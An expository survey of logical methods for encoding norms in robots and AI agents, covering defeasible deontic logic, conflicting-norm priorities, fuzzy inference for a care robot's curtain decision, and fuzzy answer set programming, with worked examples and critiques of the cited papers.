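The customer first has a duty to pay within seven days. If she misses the deadline, she has a duty to pay 5% interest, and if she fails to pay that, a duty to pay 10%. A customer who breaches the first two duties but fulfils the third has complied with the rule, though to a lower degree than one who paid on time. If the engineer writes three separate rules instead, she has broken two of them, and a compliance checker will report a violation. Governatori and colleagues hold that the law would treat her as compliant.

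That seems right for late payment, because the interest makes up for the delay. It is less convincing for their other example, a section of an Australian consumer credit act that forbids lending without a licence. They encode it as a duty not to engage in credit activity ⊗ a civil penalty of 2,000 units, so an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty counts as compliant. The section also allows up to two years in prison, which the encoding omits, and a legislature that threatens prison probably doesn't regard the penalty as an acceptable alternative. For the budget, the operator would give an absurd result, because a manager who did nothing would have complied with "review ⊗ ¬submit".

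Where the fallback does not repair the breach, it is safer to give the sanction its own rule and name the breach in its premises. Piazza and Sabatini treat parking fines like this. In the notation used here, their rule is:

double-park, [O] ¬double-park ⇒ [O] pay fine

After the driver pays, the reasoner can still derive that she parked illegally.

### A proof method that carries its exceptions along

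The parking rule comes from Piazza and Sabatini's wider proposal, called controlled sequents. A sequent is a line of a derivation stating that some conclusion follows from some premises. They attach two lists to each line: statements that must follow from what is known or required, and statements that must not. Whenever a derivation uses a norm, it adds the norm's conditions to the first list and its exceptions to the second. The derivation is a proof if every line passes the check against its lists. Otherwise, they call it a "paraproof", and its conclusion doesn't count.

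One method adapts Reiter's extensions to norms. The method is credulous, since it provably derives a duty exactly when at least one extension contains that duty. It was applied by hand to fifteen scenarios.

Piazza and Sabatini require every duty to be consistent with the facts. If a proof includes the fact that the manager has not reviewed the budget, it can show that she ought not to submit it, but not that she ought to have reviewed it. The duty to review can be proved only if that fact is left out. A program that checks compliance would have to reason both with and without the fact to find the breach.

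In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, Parent (2026) traces this difficulty to a 1996 objection by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, who asked how a system can represent a violation if the duty disappears when someone breaks it. The parking example avoids the problem because Piazza and Sabatini drop the consistency requirement there. The method can express both treatments, but the engineer has to choose one for each norm.

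### Ranking norms that conflict

Engineers can fill in the superiority relation in four ways:

- by specificity: the norm with the narrower conditions wins;
- by authority: the norm from the higher source wins, so a statute beats a company policy;
- by recency: the later norm wins;
- by explicit priority: somebody decides each pair separately.

Lawyers know the first three as *lex specialis*, *lex superior* and *lex posterior*. They often disagree. Suppose a resident of a care home has a fall, and her son asks the care robot how she is. Three invented norms apply:

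- r1 (statute, 2018): health ⇒ [O] ¬tell
- r2 (care-home policy, 2022): health, relative, fall ⇒ [O] tell
- r3 (the resident's instruction, 2026): health, relative ⇒ [O] ¬tell

Here *health* means that the question concerns a resident's health, and *relative* that a relative is asking.

| Ranking by | Priorities | The robot's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | r2 > r1, r2 > r3 | Tell the son |
| Authority | r1 > r2 | Do not tell him |
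| Recency | r3 > r2, r2 > r1 | Do not tell him |

Ranking by authority and ranking by recency give the same result only because of the resident's instruction. If she withdraws it, ranking by recency puts the 2022 policy above the 2018 statute and the robot has to tell her son, while ranking by authority still forbids the robot from telling him.

The superiority relation must not contain cycles. If specificity gives r2 > r1 and authority gives r1 > r2, each rule defeats the other, and the proof procedure can establish both duties. Somebody therefore has to rank the principles themselves. Lawyers commonly put authority first. They also have a maxim that a later general law does not displace an earlier specific one.

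These are legal conventions, and defeasible logic works just as well with the opposite order. Whether the resident's privacy matters more than her son's worry is a moral and legal question, and the symbol > only records someone's answer.

Specificity looks like the easiest principle to automate, since a program can compare the conditions of two rules. But a simple comparison confuses exceptions with contrary-to-duty obligations. Piazza and Sabatini discuss three norms about a house:

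- There ought not to be a fence.
- If there is a fence, it ought to be a white one.
- If you have a dog, there ought to be a white fence.

The second and third norms both have narrower conditions than the first and conflict with it, but only the dog owner has an exception. A fence owner without a dog has broken the first norm, even if the fence is white.

Parent separates the cases with a three-part test. A specific norm overrides a general one if their conclusions cannot both hold, the specific norm's condition is strictly narrower than the general norm's, and that narrower condition is compatible with fulfilling the general norm. Having a dog is compatible with having no fence, so the third norm overrides the general one. Having a fence is incompatible with having no fence, so the second norm applies only after a breach of the general norm.

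### Keeping the general duty alongside its exception

Parent's proposal addresses another unwanted result of exceptions. One tradition in deontic logic ranks possible situations from better to worse. In its classical form, "if A, then it ought to be that B" is true when B holds in all the best situations in which A holds. This handles broken duties well, because we can still work out what someone should do after breaking a duty by looking at the best situations in which she has broken it.

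Exceptions cause trouble when duties are defined by what happens in the best situations, as John Horty showed with rules of etiquette. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. By the first rule, nobody eats with their fingers in the best situations. If one of those situations included asparagus, it would also be among the best situations with asparagus, so by the second rule people in it would eat with their fingers. None of the best situations can therefore include asparagus, which implies that you ought not to be served any. In a care home, the norms "stay out of bedrooms at night" and "go in if the resident calls" would likewise imply that residents ought not to call.

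James Delgrande's 2020 ranking method treats eating asparagus with your fingers as just as good as eating other food without them. That lifts the ban for asparagus, but it also removes the general rule against eating with your fingers, so a compliance checker has nothing to test behaviour against.

Parent keeps Delgrande's ranking of how good situations are and adds a second ranking of how normal they are. The designer states what normally holds, for example that asparagus is not served. To test whether there is a duty to do B in circumstances A, we compare only the most normal situations in which A holds. The duty holds if at least one of them includes B and none of those without B is as good or better. For the general rule about fingers, we compare only meals without asparagus, so the rule still holds. For the exception, we compare meals with asparagus. A third rule, that you ought to put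 your napkin on your lap, still applies when asparagus is served because nothing overrides it.

Parent proves that a duty with no overriding exception carries over to any narrower circumstances in which someone could fulfil it. He also proves that certain conditions are sufficient for a general duty to survive alongside its exceptions. One of these is that the designer has declared the circumstances of every exception abnormal. This may be hard to meet in practice, because a declaration such as "residents are normally not distressed" could be false on a dementia ward.

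Parent also proves that, without any normality statements, his system with the classical reading of "ought" gives exactly the same duties as a version of constrained input/output logic, an established system that stores norms as pairs of a condition and a duty. For his own reading of "ought", he proves the match in one direction only. His system ranks norms by specificity alone, so it could not yet represent the authority ranking for the care robot. He leaves explicit priorities and computer implementation to later work.

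### Norms that people add and override in conversation

Olson and colleagues start instead with one person who keeps changing her instructions. In their example, a user called Karli first says that nobody may see her medical records. She then marries and allows her husband to know her prescriptions, and later says that her children must know about her health conditions. The system stores each statement as a record with a context, a type of behaviour and a verdict, and notes when she made it.

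The program uses norms only to check a plan it already has. The norm "You must share my health conditions with my children" therefore allows the program to answer a child's question but never prompts it to contact the children. This simplification leaves out broken duties.

By default, sharing is forbidden. A permission lifts the ban unless a prohibition defeats it, which happens in two cases:

- The prohibition covers everything that the permission covers, and Karli stated it later.
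- The prohibition applies to the act in question but doesn't cover everything that the permission covers. The order of the statements then makes no difference.

Suppose Karli first says that her children must know about her health conditions, and later says "Do not share my medical records." The later, broader prohibition cancels the earlier, narrower permission, which is the reverse of the lawyers' maxim. But if she first forbids telling her husband about her prescriptions and later allows the program to share her medical records, the narrower ban still applies. The rules thus favour withholding information, which is sensible for medical information because Karli can correct an unwanted refusal more easily than a disclosure.

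Olson and colleagues prove what happens for each type of overlap between a permission and a prohibition. They also prove that their rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible. They built the rules into a dialogue agent, SocialBot, and tested it on 1,536 synthetic conversations. In each conversation, one user states two preferences and two privacy norms, and another user then asks about the preferences. SocialBot gave the expected answer in every conversation.

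The perfect score shows that the program carries out the rules correctly, but not that the rules match what people mean. In one test conversation, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then says, "You may share my preferences about juice." The expected answer to Socrates is a refusal, because neither norm falls entirely within the other. A person might well take the permission as an exception and tell Socrates about the juice. The researchers wrote the expected answers themselves. They acknowledge they tested only one kind of action, and they are collecting conversations with real users.

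### When nobody has ranked the norms

Suppose the automated ambulance reaches the park with an emergency call, and nobody has said whether the ban on vehicles or the duty to enter comes first. Applied to these two norms, the systems give different answers:

| System | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | A contradiction |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Neither duty; entering and staying out are both weakly permitted |
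| Piazza and Sabatini | Each duty has a proof, but the two together do not |
| Parent | Both duties hold, but no duty to do both at once follows |
| Olson and colleagues | The norm that somebody stated later wins |

Olson and colleagues can always rank conflicting statements, because each one has a time stamp. This suits one person's changing wishes, but it would be a strange way to choose between two public rules, because an ambulance's behaviour could depend on which rule a clerk entered first.

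Piazza and Sabatini defend credulous reasoning about norms by arguing that a sceptical reasoner discards duties too early. In the ambulance example, credulous reasoning keeps the duty to reach the patient available to whatever component makes the final choice. Defeasible deontic logic discards both duties, so a route planner may take the shortest way, through the park or round it, as though no norm applied.

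Parent's system gives no instruction either, but it is the most useful to an investigator afterwards. Both duties still hold, so the ambulance violates one of them whichever way it goes, and the investigator could see from its log that the people who wrote the norms had left the conflict unresolved.

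## Giving vague conditions a degree of truth

The rules so far treat "highly distressed" as a fact that the robot either has or lacks, but no sensor measures distress. A robot may have a pulse sensor and a microphone, and it has to turn their readings into a condition that a rule can test. Fuzzy inference does this by grading each reading, combining the grades within each rule, pooling the results of all the rules and reducing them to one number, which the robot compares with a cut-off.

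### From two readings to one decision

In this example with invented numbers, a robot judges a user's distress from her pulse and the loudness of her voice. She is undressed and has asked the robot to open the curtains. Her pulse is 108 beats a minute and her voice reaches 64 decibels. The robot opens the curtains if her distress score is above 0.6.

The first step, fuzzification, gives each reading a degree of membership in a vague term. The designers have decided that a pulse of 80 or less is not fast at all, a pulse of 120 or more is completely fast, and the degree rises linearly in between. Her pulse of 108 is therefore fast to degree (108 − 80) / (120 − 80) = 0.7. They have drawn a similar line for "loud" from 50 to 70 decibels, and her voice is also loud to degree 0.7. Fuzzy negation subtracts a degree from 1, so her pulse is normal and her voice is quiet, each to degree 0.3.

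A term in the middle of a scale, such as "medium", needs a curve that rises and then falls. Designers often use a trapezoid, which climbs from 0 at *a* to 1 at *b*, stays at 1 until *c* and returns to 0 at *d*:

μ(x) = max(min((x − a)/(b − a), 1, (d − x)/(d − c)), 0)

The robot then applies four rules, each with a typical distress level as its output:

- fast and loud: high distress (0.8)
- fast and quiet: medium distress (0.5)
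- normal and loud: medium distress (0.5)
- normal and quiet: low distress (0.2)

All four rules apply at once, each to its own degree, and none defeats another. If the designers combine conditions with the minimum, a rule's weight is the smaller of its two conditions' degrees of truth. The rule for "fast and loud" has a weight of 0.7 and the other three have 0.3 each.

The last step is defuzzification, which turns the weighted outputs into one number. The simplest method is a weighted average:

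(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.92 / 1.6 = 0.575

The score is below 0.6, so the robot keeps the curtains closed.

Another common method gives each output level its own curve. The system cuts off each rule's output curve at the height of the rule's weight, overlays the cut shapes, and takes the centre of gravity of the combined area as the score. Two rules with the same output then count only once, at the larger weight. Counting the two medium rules once in the weighted average raises the score from 0.575 to 0.592.

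### Changing how conditions combine

The minimum is one way to translate "and", and multiplying the degrees is another. A third, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result would be negative. All three are functions called t-norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains that such functions must give the same results as classical logic when every degree is 0 or 1. They differ only for the degrees in between.

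The same user with the same readings gets these results:

| Rule | Output | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and loud | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Fast and quiet | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Normal and loud | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Normal and quiet | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Distress score | | 0.575 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| Curtains | | Closed | Open | Open |

The minimum gives the "normal and quiet" rule as much weight as the mixed ones, so much of the evidence for calm remains. The product reduces that rule's weight to 0.09, and Łukasiewicz's operator reduces it to zero, leaving only one rule with any weight. Because the average divides by the total weight, that remaining rule determines the score, so Łukasiewicz's operator produces the highest distress score even though it gives every rule its lowest weight.

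The Łukasiewicz operator can also leave the robot without a score. If her pulse were 100 and her voice 60 decibels, all four degrees would be 0.5, every Łukasiewicz weight would be 0, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The other two operators would give a score of 0.5.

A care manager reading the four rules would see the same word "and" in each, whichever operator the program used. But the operator determines whether this user's curtains open, so it is part of the norm's content and belongs in the document the care home approves.

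### A fuzzy version of the curtain rule

Assadi and Inverardi apply fuzzy inference to the curtain rule. Their robot first works out whether the user is dressed and, if she isn't, estimates her distress.

A dress or a nightgown alone reaches the user's threshold of 0.8. For other clothes, the program adds up the scores of different garments. A shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) make 0.9, so she counts as dressed. In Assadi and Inverardi's own example, a user wearing one sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) reaches 0.23, so she counts as undressed.

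The formula adds only the highest score for each type of garment, so that extra pairs of socks don't make anyone count as more dressed. The algorithm instead adds each distinct score once. A user who gave both her shirt and her trousers 0.45 would get 0.9 from the formula, but the algorithm would count 0.45 only once and treat her as undressed. Test cases in which no two garments have the same score would not reveal the error.

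The program scores distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Age has the terms young, middle-aged and old, and the other three inputs have low, medium and high. Each combination of terms has its own rule, so this one vague phrase alone requires 81 rules. A rule's weight is the minimum of its four degrees, and its output is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The distress score is the weighted average of these outputs.

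The heart-rate terms for a 40-year-old woman show how much the result depends on the curves. Her pulse is low below 60, fully medium from 90 to 153 and high above 180, with gradual changes between those ranges. Assadi and Inverardi cite Harvard Health Publishing for the medical information. The numbers 90, 153 and 180 look like target zones for exercise, because they are 50%, 85% and 100% of 220 minus her age, a common estimate of maximum heart rate. If so, they are a poor guide to distress, since a pulse of 150 would count as fully medium even if she were sitting in a chair.

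The age curves can also make the distress score insensitive to changes in vital signs. By these curves, a 40-year-old woman is young to degree 0.1, middle-aged to degree 0.29 and not old at all. Since a rule's weight is the smallest degree among its conditions, no rule can weigh more than 0.29 for her, whatever her vital signs. If her pulse rises from 161 to 172, it stays both medium and high to at least degree 0.29, so the weights and her distress score don't change. The low weights aren't visible in the score because the formula divides by their total, which always brings the result back to between 0.2 and 0.8.

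### What decides the case at 0.635

Assadi and Inverardi report one computed result, a distress score of 0.635. This is above their cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for this undressed user. They say they chose 0.6 because Medium and High distress overlap in this part of the scale, and High has the larger area and so dominates in any score above 0.6.

Their own formula suggests otherwise. They leave out the intermediate arithmetic, so the weights behind 0.635 are unknown, but we can work out what they would have to be. If Low has no weight, the only split between Medium and High that gives 0.635 is 0.55 to 0.45:

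0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635

Medium therefore outweighs High. Their weights are equal at a score of 0.65, halfway between their outputs. At a score of exactly 0.6, Medium has twice the weight of High.

Switching to areas doesn't help. The shape balances at its centre of gravity, 0.635, which is closer to 0.5, the approximate centre of the Medium region, than to 0.8, the approximate centre of High, so Medium must have the larger area.

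The claim could still hold in two cases. If Low had more than about a thirtieth of the total weight, High would have to outweigh Medium to bring the average up to 0.635, but then some rules would also indicate that the user is calm. The centres are also approximate, and if the true centre of the High region were 0.77, the two areas would be equal. A verdict that depends on such small differences is a product of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.65, the curtains would stay closed for the same woman with the same readings.

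The cut-off also seems low for "highly distressed". On Assadi and Inverardi's distress scale, 0 means quite calm, 0.5 means normal and 1 means quite distressed. They list a separate membership function for the word "highly", but their final algorithm uses only the cut-off instead. A person slightly above normal can therefore count as highly distressed.

### Why a yes-or-no action brings the boundary back

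Assadi and Inverardi turned to fuzzy logic because "highly distressed" has no sharp boundary, but their robot still acts on a sharp threshold. It keeps the curtains closed at a score of 0.600 and opens them at 0.601, exposing an undressed woman to the street.

Any system that grades its conditions and then has to choose between two actions will have a point at which it switches from one to the other. Grading is still useful because a slightly raised temperature can add to a fast pulse even when neither would be decisive alone. Separate yes-or-no tests would lose that information. But grading moves the sharp boundary from the individual readings to the final score, where a nurse or a relative will find it harder to see and to dispute.

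A designer can soften the boundary by giving the robot more than two actions. The robot could open the curtains partway, or ask the user to put on a robe, whenever the score falls between 0.5 and 0.7. This creates two boundaries instead of one, but a mistake at either does less harm because the neighbouring action is only a request. Many norms do not allow an intermediate action. For example, a robot either tells a son about his mother's fall or does not, and the most it can do with a borderline score is refer the decision to a person.

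### Elkan's objection

In 1993 the computer scientist Charles Elkan argued that fuzzy logic collapses into ordinary two-valued logic. Elkan, Berenji and colleagues (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, debated a revised version of the argument, with replies from Zadeh and many others in the field. Elkan starts with four conditions, writing t(A) for the degree of truth of A:

- t(A ∧ B) is the minimum of t(A) and t(B).
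- t(A ∨ B) is the maximum of t(A) and t(B).
- t(¬A) = 1 − t(A).
- If A and B are logically equivalent, t(A) = t(B).

In classical logic, ¬(A ∧ ¬B) and B ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B) are two ways to write "if A, then B". Elkan proves that if these count as equivalent, then for any two statements A and B, the degree of truth t(B) is either t(A) or 1 − t(A). So if one statement is completely true, every other statement must be completely true or completely false.

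For example, suppose A is "the user is shouting", with degree 0, and B is "the user is distressed", with degree 0.5. The first formula then has the value 1 − min(0, 0.5) = 1, and the second has the value max(0.5, min(1, 0.5)) = 0.5. The fourth condition requires the two values to be equal, so it does not allow B to be half true.

Dubois, Prade and Smets reply that fuzzy logicians accept the first three conditions but have never seriously considered the fourth with such a strong notion of equivalence. Elkan's pair of formulas relies on the law of excluded middle, under which "A or not A" is always true. Vague terms are supposed to break that law. If a man of 1.75 metres is tall to degree 0.5, he is also not tall to degree 0.5, and "tall or not tall" is only half true of him. Other classical laws survive, such as the equivalence of "A and A" with A.

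Later writers mostly agree with the replies to Elkan. In *On Elkan's theorems*, Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) give much simpler proofs to argue that Elkan's claims about a collapse are unwarranted. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk also rejects the paradox, but says fuzzy logicians still need a positive reason for using their logic to model vagueness.

The theorem is correct, but it does not make fuzzy logic inconsistent, because nobody has to accept the fourth condition. In his answer to the replies, however, Elkan notes that engineers may use such an equivalence, perhaps inadvertently, when they compile a set of rules into a simpler form. This rewriting is harmless when atoms are two-valued, but it can move a score across a cut-off when they are graded, so a tool that simplifies rules classically should not be used on a fuzzy rule base.

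Elkan's other argument may matter more for norms. Fuzzy logic was already a commercial success in controllers, such as the image stabilizer of a Matsushita camcorder. He attributed this success to features of the controllers that had little to do with fuzzy logic. The typical controller had fewer than 100 rules and often fewer than 20. Its rules went directly from sensor readings to settings, with no rule using another's output, and engineers or learning algorithms adjusted the numbers until the device worked well. He thought any other rule-based method with adjustable numbers would work as well.

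Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center answered that controllers need so few rules because each fuzzy term covers a wide range of values. He also described controllers in which one level of rules feeds the next. His first point seems right, and it applies equally to care robots. But a camera's engineers can measure how much the picture shakes and try to reduce it, while there is no comparable measure of whether the curtain robot did the right thing.

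### Are the degrees really probabilities?

De Silva and Attikiouzel, two critics in the same debate, imagine a plane crash in a remote place. Nobody knows whether a passenger, John Doe, survived, so a fuzzy system gives "John Doe is alive" a degree of truth of 0.5. It must then give "John Doe is dead" 0.5 as well, and the minimum rule makes it half true that he is both dead and alive. They conclude that a machine meant to reason as people do needs probability theory.

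In their reply to Elkan, Dubois, Prade and Smets insist on distinguishing vagueness from uncertainty about facts, which also answers this example. John Doe is either alive or dead, and the 0.5 expresses only ignorance about which, so the fuzzy rules for "and" and "not" do not apply to it.

If a designer does apply fuzzy rules to probabilities, the choice of operator becomes an assumption about how the events go together, probably one the designer hasn't noticed making. Elkan points out that the probabilities of two statements do not determine the probability that both are true. Suppose a classifier is 70% confident that the user is crying and another is 70% confident that she is trembling. The probability that she is doing both lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and it is 0.49 if the two are independent. These are the Łukasiewicz, minimum and product results from the worked example, so each operator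 corresponds to a different assumption about how often crying and trembling occur together.

Elkan doubts that the line between degrees of truth and probabilities is as firm as the replies suggest. The degree to which a height of 1.80 metres is "tall" might be the probability that someone would call a person of that height tall. This reading has the practical advantage that others can check where the numbers come from. If 80 out of 100 residents say that a woman in a robe is dressed, then "dressed" is true of her to degree 0.8. But the minimum is then no longer a safe rule for "and", so the designers would also have to ask people about combinations of conditions.

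Assadi and Inverardi call their garment scores "possibilities". In possibility theory, which Zadeh introduced in 1978, the possibility of a set of alternatives is the highest possibility of any one of them. They use this rule to explain why a second pair of socks adds nothing. But their program adds the scores of a shirt and trousers, which possibility theory does not do, so the scores work more like points towards a total.

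### Who sets the numbers, and on what evidence

The user seems the right person to set the garment scores and the clothing threshold, because these numbers describe how much exposure she minds, and nobody else knows that better.

The curves for blood pressure, temperature and pulse, by contrast, are claims about how distress affects the body, so other people can test them, for instance by comparing the robot's scores with the ratings of nurses who know the residents. Assadi and Inverardi report no such comparison. A fast pulse may come from exercise, fever or medication, and a frightened person taking a drug that slows the heart may have a normal pulse.

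The cut-off of 0.6 depends on a value judgement as well as on evidence. Lowering it exposes more undressed users who are not very upset to view, while raising it makes the robot refuse more users who are in real distress. Medical data cannot determine how many mistakes of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other. Assadi and Inverardi derive the cut-off from the shape of the output curves, which does not take this trade-off into account.

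Small changes to any of these numbers can alter what the system does. In the worked example with the minimum, suppose the designers count a pulse as completely fast at 115 instead of 120. The user's pulse of 108 is then fast to degree 0.8, her distress score rises from 0.575 to 0.607, and the curtains open. It would be hard to find evidence that favours 120 over 115.

In other cases the exact numbers hardly matter. In his contribution to the 1994 debate, B. Chandrasekaran recalls an experiment on Mycin, a medical expert system from the 1970s that attached certainty factors to its rules. When researchers replaced those factors with much coarser ones, Mycin solved its cases as well as before, because it had enough medical knowledge to separate the right answers clearly from the wrong ones. Similarly, before the robot goes into service, its designers can test a fuzzy norm by varying the curves,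 the operator and the cut-off to see which users get a different decision. Those users' cases need a person's judgement.

Chandrasekaran also doubts that one operator can suit every rule. When he and his colleagues modelled medical diagnosis, they found that physicians combined the same two signs differently depending on the suspected disease. They therefore abandoned a general formula and recorded how the experts combined the evidence in each context. Signs of distress are also likely to combine in different ways. A high temperature and a fast pulse together may only mean that the user has a fever, but a fast pulse and crying point much more strongly to distress.

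### What people have built

Most fuzzy systems in machine ethics estimate a risk and leave the decision to something else. Dyoub and Lisi presented one such system in *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, a 2024 workshop paper. They define ethical risk as the risk of causing any kind of harm to people, including mental harm, loss of privacy and discrimination. A decision engine sends the facts of a case to the fuzzy component, which returns a level of risk, and the engine chooses an action to reduce that risk. They illustrate the design with a medical case.

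This division of labour improves on the curtain robot because risk can stay graded until the end, so the engine can match a moderate risk with a moderate response. Fuzzy logic does not settle the ethical question, because the engine still needs a norm that sets how much risk is acceptable.

Assadi and Inverardi survey the other attempts. In 2021, Sholla, Mir and Chishti published two systems for the internet of things (networks of connected everyday devices), one using fuzzy rules and one combining fuzzy rules with a neural network. In a 2022 master's thesis at the Florida Institute of Technology, Smith designed ethical agents for drones, which Assadi and Inverardi describe as simulation-based. In 2024, Griffin, Ghahremani and Gegov extended a version of Prolog with a fuzzy expert system for evaluating AI ethics. Assadi and Inverardi class all of these as partial because they assess risks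 or represent ethical concepts without carrying out the whole process from measurement to decision. They conclude that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions "remain unexplored".

Sholla, who worked on both systems for connected devices, gives a similar assessment in *Ethical reasoning in technology*, a 2024 review written with Reshi. The review finds that no computational approach to ethics is yet adequate and that logic-based systems are mostly at an early stage.

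Two works outside Assadi and Inverardi's survey are relevant to their conclusion, but neither seems to overturn it. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) goes further than the earlier risk assessments by covering how to check fuzzy models of ethical decisions, using the example of a patient who refuses medication. That weakens the claim that nobody has explored validation, but checking a model still falls short of testing a machine among the people it serves. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (April 2026) applies SLEEC rules while a system is running, but uses abstract state machines rather than fuzzy inference.

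Assadi and Inverardi present their method as helping to fill the gap. It covers the whole process, from garments and vital signs to a decision about the curtains. But by their own standard, it is not yet a validated system, because its only published result is the score of 0.635, without the readings or weights needed to reproduce it.

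## Combining degrees of truth with exceptions

Suppose an undressed user asks a robot to open the curtains, and the robot judges the statement "she is highly distressed" to be true to degree 0.45. In defeasible logic, the exception for distress can defeat the duty to keep the curtains closed only if its premises hold, and this premise holds only partly. Fuzzy inference can calculate with 0.45, but it has no way for one rule to defeat another. Neither logic alone determines whether the exception defeats the duty, weakens it or leaves it unchanged.

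### Three answers for a half-satisfied exception

Assadi and Inverardi's robot applies a cut-off first and reasons afterwards. With their cut-off of 0.6, a score of 0.45 makes "highly distressed" false. If the robot then applies defeasible rules, it cannot prove r3's premise, so r2 yields the full duty to keep the curtains closed. The superiority relation and the proof procedure work as before. But the robot now reasons about this user exactly as it would about a calm one, so no later rule can make it respond to her moderate distress, for example by calling a nurse.

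A second method lets the exception reduce the duty's strength. With her distress at 0.45, the duty to keep the curtains closed drops to 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, and the duty to open them has strength 0.45. Nobody has to decide at what level distress begins to count. But the robot still has to act, and if it follows the stronger duty, it will open the curtains whenever her distress exceeds 0.5. This cut-off comes from the subtraction, not from a judgement about distress and privacy.

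Partial exceptions can also add up. If the room is also dark to degree 0.45, the duty to keep the curtains closed has strength 0.55 when the designers combine conditions with the minimum, 0.30 with the product, and 0.10 with Łukasiewicz's operator.

The third method uses only the order of the strengths, as possibilistic logic does. Each fact and rule gets a rank between 0 and 1, and a conclusion is as strong as the weakest item in its best proof. Suppose the designers rank the request rule at 0.3, the privacy rule at 0.7 and the distress rule at 0.9, and enter her distress at 0.45. The duty to keep the curtains closed then has strength 0.7, and the duty to open them has strength 0.45, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.45. Because these duties conflict, the logic keeps only conclusions stronger than 0.45. The curtains therefore stay closed, and the duty to keep them closed retains its full strength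 of 0.7.

Ranks are easier to defend than exact numbers, because any other numbers in the same order would give the same result. But the method compares a person's distress with the importance of a norm, as if both lay on one scale. It also discards too many norms. One about greeting the user, ranked at 0.3, would lapse during the conflict even though greetings have nothing to do with curtains.

All three methods keep the curtains closed at 0.45, but they disagree about more distressed users:

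| Distress | Cut-off at 0.6 | Stronger duty wins | Order of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| 0.55 | Closed | Open | Closed |
| 0.65 | Open | Open | Closed |
| 0.75 | Open | Open | Open |

The choice also depends on whether 0.45 measures confidence or degree of truth. *Reducing Fuzzy Answer Set Programming to Model Finding in Fuzzy Logics* (Janssen, Schockaert and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes possibilistic logic programs, which handle uncertainty, from fuzzy ones, which express how intensely something holds. Ranks therefore suit a classifier's confidence that the user is crying, but not the degree to which she is visibly upset.

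### Fuzzy answer set programming

Fuzzy answer set programming generalizes the weakening of a duty by subtraction. Lee and Wang (2025) explain in *Fuzzy Propositional Formulas under the Stable Model Semantics* that researchers combine answer set programming with fuzzy logic because answer sets allow only true and false, while fuzzy logic by itself is monotonic and does not support default reasoning.

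*Fuzzy Answer Set Computation via Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Alviano and Peñaloza, 2015) uses a version in which a rule holds if its conclusion is at least as true as its conditions, and "not x" has degree 1 minus the degree of x. We test a guess as in the two-valued case, except that we replace each "not x" with the number the guess gives it, then work out the lowest degrees that satisfy all the rules.

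For the four-line curtain program, with *a* and *u* fully true and *h* at 0.45, this gives *n* = *s* = 0.55 and *o* = 0.45. If her distress (*h*) rises to 0.7, *n* falls to 0.3 and *o* rises to 0.7. A new reading can therefore partly withdraw a conclusion, which neither fuzzy nor nonmonotonic logic allows on its own.

An example from the literature is about trust in a social network. Alice trusts Bob to degree 0.8, and by default her trust stays the same over time. A conflict of degree 0.2 then acts as a partial exception to the default and lowers her trust to 0.6.

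Adding the principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden makes the curtain program's result depend heavily on the operator used for "and". The principle acts as a constraint requiring "o and n" to have degree 0. Łukasiewicz's operator gives 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0, so the program keeps its answer set. The minimum operator gives 0.45, so the program has no answer set and the robot gets no instruction.

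Other problems arise when a rule depends on its own negation. With two truth values, the program "a if not a" has no answer set. In the fuzzy version, *a* must equal 1 − *a*, so the only solution is 0.5. The faulty encouragement rule for the exercise robot has the same structure. The two-valued solver returned nothing, which would alert the engineer, but a fuzzy solver returns 0.5 as the degree to which the robot ought to encourage the user. This looks like an ordinary borderline case, and with a cut-off of 0.6 the robot would never encourage anyone.

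An engineer can force an atom a to be fully true or fully false by adding the rule a ← a ⊕ a, where ⊕ adds two degrees up to a maximum of 1. Alviano and Peñaloza call this a crispifying rule. Any degree above 0 then has to grow to 1. This removes the solution 0.5 from "a if not a", so the program again has no answer set and the engineer can see the mistake.

A crispifying rule cannot replace a cut-off, however. Crispifying rules for *o* and *n* in the curtain program would raise 0.45 and 0.55 to 1, so the robot would have two complete and opposite duties. A crispifying rule for *h* would make any distress, however slight, count as high distress.

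The pair of rules "a if not b" and "b if not a" has two answer sets in the two-valued case. Lee and Wang show that it has infinitely many in the fuzzy case, because *a* can take any degree *x* as long as *b* has 1 − *x*. The curtain rule has this structure when nobody has ranked the request against privacy. The two-valued program could list both options for a person to choose between, but a fuzzy solver that returns one solution might report a duty of 0.37 to open the curtains, with no indication that the number was arbitrary.

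Blondeel, Schockaert and colleagues illustrate this combination in *Fuzzy Answer Set Programming* with a door that is open to the degree that it is not closed, and closed to the degree that it is not open. They then add the fact that the door is open to at least degree 0.6, and give "open 0.6, closed 0.4" as an answer set. The added fact rules out every solution in which the door is open to a lesser degree, but by their definitions "open 0.8, closed 0.2" is still an answer set, so partial evidence reduces the number of possible answers but leaves more than one.

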